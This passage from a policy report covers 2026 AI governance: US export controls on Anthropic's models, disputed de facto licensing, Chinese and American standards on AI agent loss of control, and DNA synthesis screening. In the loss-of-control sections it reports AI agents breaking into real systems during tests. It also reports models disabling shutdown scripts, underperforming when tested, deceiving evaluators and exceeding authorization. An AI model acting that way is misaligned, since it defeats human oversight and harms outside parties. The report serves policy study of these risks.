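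The order's legal basis was strongest for barring Anthropic's foreign engineers from the weights, which are plainly technology. Its commercial effect came from the ban on ordinary users, which was much more doubtful legally. Those doubts were of little immediate help to Anthropic that Friday evening. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A willful violation of the 2018 act can bring 20 years in prison. Anthropic objected publicly but complied within hours.

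The letter created a legal duty, step four on the five-step scale, for only one company and two models. It had a named party, a consequence and, at least in form, legal authority.

After the department gave little explanation, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and who in the administration would decide to restore access. A software company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, arguing that the act does not cover remote access. Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week later, which makes a court ruling on that question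 less likely.

### Why the controls ended

Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place for certain partners. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an attached list. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, became available to the public later.

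Another letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, under which a license was "no longer required" for any export of them. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it works more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the closest the public record comes to showing a decision that drew on CAISI's testing, though only Anthropic has described the results. Those results also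 raise a question about the original order, because Commerce had found the old safeguards too weak for the model to stay on the market.

The other change was that Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign its own technical staff to help the evaluators. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Lutnick's letter of June 26 mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models.

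These promises go well beyond Biden's order, which required a report. Anthropic describes them as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation on testing, and it had been working with officials on the June order before the dispute began. But it announced them on the day it got its product back. If Anthropic had to make these promises to regain its market, they were a condition of access, whatever either side calls them. As reported, neither the June 26 letter nor the June 30 letter sets out a test that other developers could use to judge whether their own models could face the same treatment.

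In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei had argued for this a few days earlier and warned about political favoritism. He had recent grounds for the warning, because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk less than four months before.

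### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, its next series of models. On June 26, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials, and said publicly that the government had asked it to do so. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

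Commerce sent OpenAI no letter requiring it to wait. But Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the company had no real choice after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. In October he repeated the charge in the legal publication Lawfare, calling the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

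In the August article for the think tank, Conner argues that officials now decide what standard a powerful model must meet, which organizations see it first, and when the public may use it. Conner thinks no single one of these steps amounts to licensing, but that together they have the same effect. Conner also worries about how a president could use this power in secret. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale.

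The argument has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calls the voluntary program an involuntary system of preapproval and notes that its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. RANE, a risk consultancy, worries more about the economic cost and warns that limits on American models could let Chinese competitors win in foreign markets.

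The administration maintains that the program is voluntary and can point to section 3(c) of its own order. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework officials finished in the summer covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers and can choose to submit under agreed security terms. The framework expressly excludes open models once their developers have released them. On this account, the Anthropic order was a separate response to a particular flaw in a product already on sale, and it lasted 18 days.

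No developer has had to apply for a license to launch a model, and the export-control statute existed long before the June order. The Anthropic letter worked as a recall, which many regulators can order without licensing the product first.

Section 3(c), however, provides only that section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing. It does not stop an agency from reaching a similar result under another law, as Commerce did ten days later. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June order as typical of an administration that governs by wide executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules.

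The disagreement is about what would happen to a developer that refused. The closest thing to an answer is Sacks's own account, in which officials made a request, Anthropic turned it down, and a license requirement backed by criminal penalties followed. OpenAI received its request two weeks later and agreed. These are only two cases, and Anthropic's is unusual because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, but they are enough for a sensible legal department to assume that the next request is not purely voluntary. In practice, the framework has therefore moved from guidance to a condition of access (step three) for American developers of closed models with strong hacking abilities.

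"Licensing" may be too generous a word, because a developer that wants to release a closed model has no published criteria to work from. Applicants for a license can normally read the criteria and appeal a denial. The exemption for open models is also hard to reconcile with the program's aim, since anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic has asked for much the same. Such a law would turn an unstated condition into a legal duty that companies could read in advance and challenge.

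### The unpublished framework

The White House told reporters that it had met the order's August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details. On August 3 a group of Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration asking for answers, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a review by the law firm Spencer Fane.

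Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it agreed to narrow its request to the framework, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners, and any record of the legal authority for the two programs.

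The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on October 30 that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and claimed that every page was exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list of the records, which includes a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal government deliberations.

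Classification is the strongest of these grounds, because a published benchmark for hacking would help developers and attackers prepare for it. It is a weaker reason for withholding the entire document, including details such as the name of the official a developer should contact. The claim about internal deliberations looks weak because the document is finished and the government shares it with half a dozen companies. A judge may eventually review these claims. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether the framework contains any consequence for refusing, so they cannot tell whether it is in effect a binding requirement.

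Conner's article in Lawfare lists other questions that outsiders cannot answer, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute has tested American models before release since 2024 and helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

### Control over models in China

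Chinese developers can read the measures and the testing standard behind the filing system, but not the officials' own test questions. Nearly everything in the American framework is secret, but it focuses on hacking ability, which the Chinese standard does not cover.

China also has export controls on AI. In August 2020 the commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that require an export license. The additions included speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces, and software that recommends content based on personal data. Two weeks earlier Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the new entries gave Beijing a say over any sale that included the app's recommendation algorithm.

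The ministries cited technical progress, economic cooperation with other countries and "national economic security", but not preventing harm from AI. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so readers of a translation may overestimate what the text commits to. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, has broader aims that include national security and preventing the spread of weapons. A control on models that could help build a biological weapon would fit those aims.

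Despite the 2020 entries, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, went on to publish the weights of powerful models that anyone abroad could download. Commerce's letter to Anthropic also had limited reach. It could keep foreign users from using Fable 5, but it had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which had found the same software flaws.

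## AI agents and loss of control in national standards

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models because people might use them to attack computers. AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks on their own, might also attack computers without instructions from anyone, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. This is part of a wider problem called loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction. Loss of control could be as mild as an agent opening a file without permission, or as severe as a system copying itself to other computers and resisting every attempt to shut it down.

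Neither country has a national law or standard that requires companies to keep agents under control. China began work on a mandatory standard in 2026, while American federal agencies have published voluntary advice.

### Three versions of China's framework

TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework treated loss of control as a distant possibility. Its list of ethical risks from using AI ended with a future system that might gather resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. The closest countermeasure was for operators in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, to have effective emergency controls. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reprinted the committee's English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

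The second version added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and the Carnegie Endowment noted the drafters' growing concern about the subject. It also added concrete measures such as kill switches and version rollback, which is why Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

Version 3.0 describes part of the danger as having already happened. Citing industry reports, TC260 writes that some models rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and that others detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of their isolated environment and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely matches the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

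The new version lists this behavior among the inherent risks of models, along with false answers. A model pursuing a goal may get around safeguards and even start "actively deceiving evaluators, hiding its real abilities or refusing user instructions" (translated from the Chinese). The fifth principle aims to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could outrun human judgment.

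| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the danger | AI might one day become self-aware and seize control | The same danger, with a new principle on preventing it | Some models have already resisted shutdown, deceived testers and entered real systems |
| Place in the framework | Ethical risks of using AI | Principles and long-term risks | Principles, model risks and cyberattack risks |
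| Notable countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Kill switches, version rollback, activity logs | Repeated testing, three layers of checks, a risk framework for agents |

A kill switch is less reliable if an agent can edit the script that controls it. Version 3.0 puts more weight on checks throughout a system's life. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. The framework depends on testing, but the same report quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology center, as saying that routine professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing.

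The framework has a separate appendix on agents, which fills nine of the 47 pages of the Chinese text. It sorts agents' weaknesses into four groups: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. If an office agent is allowed to read email and pay invoices, for example, a thief could steal its login, or plant a false bank account number in its memory and wait for the next payment. These failures are less dramatic than an AI takeover, and regulators can test for them more easily.

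The drafters also had political support. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the fifth principle of version 3.0 repeats that list. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American nonprofit MIRI. MIRI wants governments to agree on limits to advanced AI, so it has a reason to choose encouraging statements. Before the Hugging Face breach, however, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

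### The May 2026 opinions on agents

CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions on agents on May 8, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the Opinions as the first Chinese document to treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right rather than as another layer on language models.

They are meant to promote agents as much as to control them, because they carry out the State Council's AI+ Opinions. The commercial stakes were already visible just over two weeks earlier, when, according to the policy commentary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus.

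In the translation by the China newsletter Sinocism, safety and reliability are "bottom-line requirements" for the whole development process. The ministries want tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior. They support mandatory standards in health care, transportation, media and public security, and encourage companies to follow the relevant standards in the meantime. The text also sorts an agent's decisions into three tiers, from those only a person may make to those the agent may make alone.

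Some industry notes claim that these opinions became enforceable on July 15, 2026. Nair (2026), in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, writes that China put "two binding regulations" into effect that day. Only the measures on companion chatbots, which took effect on July 15, were binding. The mistake is easy to make because CAC was involved in both texts and issued the measures on April 10, four weeks before the opinions.

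The legal form of the opinions rules out the claim that they bind companies. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties, and ministries normally title their rules "measures" or "provisions". The companion text is a set of measures with its own fines. "Opinions" are policy documents, and Xinhua's official English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "implementation guidelines". The ministries also use the opinions to seek mandatory standards for agents, which they would have little reason to do if the text already bound companies.

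An agent can still fall under the companion measures if it offers sustained emotional interaction. A coding or travel-booking agent normally does not, so its developer gained no new obligations under the measures on July 15. The opinions are at most at step two of the scale.

### A mandatory standard for agents

TC260 writes its standards in working groups of officials, research institutes and companies. Its AI safety group, WG9, prepares drafts and votes on whether they are ready for public comment. CAC guides the work, and institutions close to it often lead the writing. The national internet emergency center organized version 2.0 of the framework. Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology center first among the drafters of version 3.0.

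Agents were already on the committee's agenda for 2026, in its work plan and in a report on agent standards. At a WG9 meeting in Shanghai on July 18, members discussed progress on a mandatory national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, according to Sina's *六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). They also voted to seek comment on six technical documents on the safe use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government.

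Those six documents are weaker than what the May opinions call for, because they are guidance that companies will not have to follow. They overlap with the opinions' list in health and, roughly, in media. The only mandatory text discussed at the meeting was the general one on agents.

In late July, the technology news site ITBear reported in *智能体安全强制性国家标准立项* (2026) that China had formally started work on a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety. The standard is meant to cover agents that serve the public and to turn broad policy goals into measurable requirements, including that an agent can recognize risks, leave a traceable record of its decisions and stop in an emergency. The article reads partly like publicity for China Mobile, one of the drafters, so its description of the standard may not match the final text.

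A mandatory standard passes through these stages.

1. A central government department proposes the project, and the national standards administration normally invites comments on the proposal for at least 30 days.
2. The standards administration puts the project on its drafting plan. The department then organizes the writing and may give the job to a technical committee.
3. The department publishes a draft and accepts comments for at least 60 days. China may also have to notify the World Trade Organization if the standard could affect trade.
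4. Experts review the revised text.
5. The department submits the text for approval, and the authorities publish it with a GB number.
6. Companies usually get a transition period before the standard takes effect.

The rules on mandatory standards normally allow up to 24 months between the second stage and submission in the fifth. A project listed in July 2026 would therefore have until July 2028 to be submitted, with approval and a transition period to follow. The later stages can go quickly. The public draft of the standard on labeling AI content came out in September 2024, and companies had to comply from September 2025. At the same pace, an agent standard with a public draft in early 2027 would bind companies in early 2028.

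Existing laws would then give the standard legal authority, so the commitment would move to step four without a new AI law. The Standardization Law forbids companies from selling products or providing services that do not meet a mandatory standard, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet such standards.

Agents are harder to test than labels. With an agent that books and pays for trips, an inspector can press the stop button halfway through a booking to see whether the agent halts, then read the log to check who approved the payment. Testing whether the agent would hide its actions is much less reliable because, according to version 3.0, models recognize tests and change their behavior. The final standard will probably focus on the stop button, permissions and logs. This would protect ordinary users but reveal little about a model that behaves well only when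 watched.

Regulators may also want to sort products by risk before testing them. TC260 has a separate draft standard on grading AI applications, and the framework grades them by where people use them, how capable they are and how widely they are used. A payment agent with 50 million users could face much stricter checks than a calendar assistant in a small office. Companies could avoid the stricter checks if they can place their own products in a low grade.

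### Voluntary commitments and the ministry's benchmark

While China prepares the mandatory standard, its AI developers regulate themselves partly through voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, helps run the alliance. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their models against attacks before release and to be more open about safety.

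Nobody can fine a company for breaking these promises, and outsiders have little evidence about whether the companies keep them. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, had made an earlier promise that was easier to check. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, and it missed the deadline. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, did better. It published a framework for extreme risks in July 2025 and tested a range of models for dangers such as deception and self-replication.

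The think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, AI Safety in China reported. In *AI越界警示* (October 2026), Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, described CAICT's attempts to reproduce the incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Some frontier models went beyond their authorization and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Hu did not name the models.

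Hu cautioned that some of the tests switch off safeguards that a public product would have, and that behavior resembling deception does not show that a model has human intentions. But Hu also argued that a line in a prompt forbidding internet access cannot replace a network barrier. The article urges companies to put the industry's safety commitments into practice. The criticism carries weight because Hu works for the institution that helped organize those commitments.

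The industry ministry has a separate project for testing models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research center under the ministry invited companies and experts on July 13, 2026, to help build a safety benchmark, with applications due the next day. The benchmark will score generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated stress tests with human oversight.

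The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, the standard behind the chatbot filing system. If the ministry has adopted that list, the benchmark will leave out loss of control, as the standard does. An agent could then score well and still have a serious tendency to exceed its permissions. Helping to build the benchmark is voluntary, although the research center wants the result to support compliance work.

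### American standards for agents

The White House plan of July 2025 recommended research on controlling AI and better preparation for AI incidents. Federal work on agents has since gone through NIST. Its testing center, CAISI, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols and security research. As of July 6, the Congressional Research Service still knew of no federal guidance specifically on agents, according to Nair.

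The federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more an aspiration than a description (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). In federal documents from the autumn of 2026, CAISI appears as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a "super intelligence agent" is an ordinary AI agent.

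| NIST publication, 2026 | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two blog posts on agent identity | August 27 and October 27 | Early advice |
| Ten practices for incidents in training and testing, with two other agencies | October | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| Report on a workshop about AI incidents | November 2 | Final, but only reports findings |
| Classification of attacks on agents and defenses | November 9 | Draft, open for comment until December 18 |

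*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) are blog posts in a series on how computer systems should recognize agents and decide what they may do. An agent that logs in with its owner's password looks exactly like its owner, so a bank cannot set a lower spending limit for the agent alone. Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework also describes this weakness.

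The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deal most directly with loss of control. They are mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The document recommends giving agents only the access they need, limiting their contact with each other and with the internet, and building a way to stop them quickly. It also advises developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit flaws in their surroundings. The last practices cover notifying affected parties, the government and the public.

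A "control incident" in these practices is a significant action by an AI agent that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits or weakens human oversight. The action counts even if it happens in a test and harms no outsider. It does not count if the agent was obeying an instruction planted by a hacker, because someone instructed it. The agencies also define a near-miss as a case where an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not happen.

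The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits this definition, but a California official decided that it did not meet the reporting threshold under SB 53. The voluntary federal document therefore defines an incident more broadly than the state law, which can lead to fines.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) also describes the ten practices as voluntary, so a company that tells nobody about an incident breaks no federal rule by ignoring them. An earlier incident shows the problem of late notice. One of OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian government health insurance portal without authorization in June 2026. OpenAI emailed a public government mailbox about it on September 10, according to China Central Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), carried by a youth news site.

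NIST's next steps are more documents of the same kind, all at step two of the scale. The White House plan prompted a May workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work, including an update to the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and possible new resources for model developers. NIST's draft classification of attacks, announced in a bulletin on November 9, 2026, is meant to supply common terms for later standards.

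### Which country is nearer to a duty

China is closer than the United States to a national requirement on controlling AI agents. It is preparing a mandatory standard, its laws would make that standard binding, and its leader has named loss of control as a problem. In the United States, NIST cannot write mandatory standards for private companies, and no federal agency has proposed a rule on controlling agents.

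California is ahead of both national governments on disclosure because SB 53 already requires safety frameworks that cover loss of control. But the law lets companies choose their own safeguards, while the Chinese standard is supposed to specify what an agent must be able to do.

The two approaches also apply at different stages. China's standard, as ITBear describes it, concerns agents that serve the public, so it would not cover a laboratory's private tests. A Chinese developer could therefore meet every requirement and still run a dangerous experiment without any regulator knowing. The Hugging Face attack happened during a private test. The American practices are written for such tests but are not binding.

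The committee could weaken the Chinese standard before it takes effect by dropping the hardest requirements, as it did when it left the 2024 warnings about self-replication and weapons out of the chatbot standard. It could also turn the project into a recommended standard. The State Council's adoption targets for agents would create pressure to do so, because the companies that have to meet those targets would also have to pay for any expensive testing the standard required.

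A weaker standard could still affect providers through the filing system. Provincial CAC offices already ask for more than the written chatbot standard requires, and reviewers could ask the provider of a public agent to demonstrate its stop button before they issue a filing number. That would make the requirement a condition of access (step three), perhaps before the standard is finished. Open models would remain a gap because, as version 3.0 acknowledges, users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot update every downloaded copy.

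The quickest way to make the ten practices binding in the United States is through California. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office could designate them as an alternative to its own reporting rules, but only if it found them at least as strict. Their broad definition of an incident might also discourage developers from choosing them. Federal agencies could instead write the practices into their contracts.

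## Screening of DNA synthesis orders

Most safety rules for AI apply to the companies that build or offer models. The White House plan of July 2025 also called for enforceable screening of orders placed with companies that make DNA. Agencies issued no such rule for more than fifteen months. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued one for federally funded research, but the rule's purchasing requirements have not yet taken effect.

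### Why AI plans mention DNA suppliers

Researchers can send a DNA sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by mail. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests. Some also own a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site.

Someone planning an attack could misuse DNA synthesis services to obtain genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. Lack of expertise has stopped most people from trying, and AI may weaken that obstacle. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, writes that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. But a chatbot can only give advice, and the person still has to get the material. Screening DNA orders therefore works whichever model the buyer consulted, including an open model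 with its safeguards removed.

The supplier checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and software compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go out as usual. If a vaccine laboratory's order produces a match, the supplier's staff can call the laboratory's university to confirm the project. If the buyer has no institution and cannot explain the order, the staff can refuse the order and report the buyer.

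### The 2024 framework

The US government first published guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA. Industry turned the guidance into its own standards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then led to a stricter approach. On April 29, 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which it presented as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology.

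*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes the framework as a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Scientists with federal money had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, so suppliers that wanted those customers had to comply. This requirement put the commitment at step three of the scale.

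The weak point was how suppliers proved that they complied. In a notice, Rutgers University told its researchers that, from April 26, 2025, suppliers had to post a public statement that they followed the policy. These statements could contain little detail. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long, and in it the company "self-attests" that it complies but does not explain how it screens.

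On May 5, 2025, nine days after that start date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days, which mattered most for laboratories without federal funding, according to ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). The White House AI plan, released less than two weeks before the 90-day deadline, also called for OSTP to bring government and industry together to build a way for suppliers to share data on fraudulent or malicious customers. Without such a system, a buyer rejected by one company can try another.

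The deadline passed without a replacement, leaving it unclear which rules applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* says the May order "countermanded" the funding requirements, while the Wilson Center, in its audit of the White House plan, treated the 2024 framework as still applying to federal life sciences funding. The health department said on its page only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. A cautious university probably kept buying from suppliers that had posted a statement, but a university that stopped checking for one ran little risk.

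The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with enforcement mechanisms by August 27, 2026, and no OSTP-led mechanism for sharing customer data. The auditors acknowledged that some of the work might not be public. A data-sharing arrangement could exist without being public, but buyers would need to see a purchasing rule to follow it.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House released the replacement, the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (NSTM-6), 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Like the 2024 framework, the policy controls suppliers through their federally funded customers, but it adds outside checks.

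| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own public statement | Screening through a tool that NIST has verified, and a place on a public list |
| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
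| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions offline |

Under the policy, NIST writes the screening standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and tests screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their screening. The health department, together with the Department of Agriculture, publishes the list of approved "Adherent Suppliers", according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

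The penalties are much heavier than any in OMB's rules on buying chatbots. A grant recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, so a university that hides a violation could face a fraud suit.

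Even so, the commitment belongs at step three, because a laboratory can avoid all of these penalties by not taking federal money. The government is also phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it will not take full effect until October 2027. The new version is much easier to enforce than the Biden version, but the 50-nucleotide minimum will apply about a year later than the Biden schedule's date of October 13, 2026.

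The policy only partly meets the White House plan's call for suppliers to share data with each other. According to NTI, screeners and suppliers report to the government, and NIST will standardize how and when they do so. The FBI might connect two suspicious orders placed with different companies, but the second company would not necessarily know about the first order when it decided whether to ship.

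Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, collects their views. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but notes that it does not cover orders below 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the rules cover only new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Gronvall also notes that DNA synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

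The rules for benchtop DNA synthesizers may be the hardest to carry out. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA security, called the policy a big step the day after its release. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they could tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

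The policy does not cover private companies or individuals who buy DNA with their own money. According to NTI, agencies are asked to apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the policy gives them no means of doing so. A supplier with both covered and uncovered buyers may find it simplest to screen everyone. A supplier with only uncovered buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and can charge less than competitors that do.

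This explains why much of the industry wants a law. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers meeting American standards would gain an advantage, while those that refuse would lose access to the world's largest synthesis market. Companies that already screen would pay little extra to comply, so their support is less generous than it may look. It still removes the kind of opposition that weakened California's AI bills.

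The AI industry joined them in June 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The requirement would apply to other companies' products, but it would also protect the AI companies by making their models' advice less useful to an attacker.

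Three bills in Congress address screening. S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 both have bipartisan support, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them. The merged bill would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding, and would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. H.R. 3029, which Representative Andrea Salinas introduced in April 2025, is narrower and directs NIST to develop best practices and technical standards for screening, according to congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation.

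For private buyers, the commitment is still at step one. A bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress. If a merged bill passed in spring 2027, the Commerce Department's rules would be due in spring 2028.

### Why the replacement took so long

Agencies already had the power to attach conditions to grants, so a lack of legal authority does not explain the delay. They used that power for the 2024 framework and again in November 2026. The lack of broader authority does explain why the policy covers only federally funded work. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for clearer authorization from Congress to regulate DNA synthesis, perhaps under the statutes that already control dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins,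 2026) lists limited jurisdiction and gridlock in Congress among the main obstacles, even though both parties and the industry support screening.

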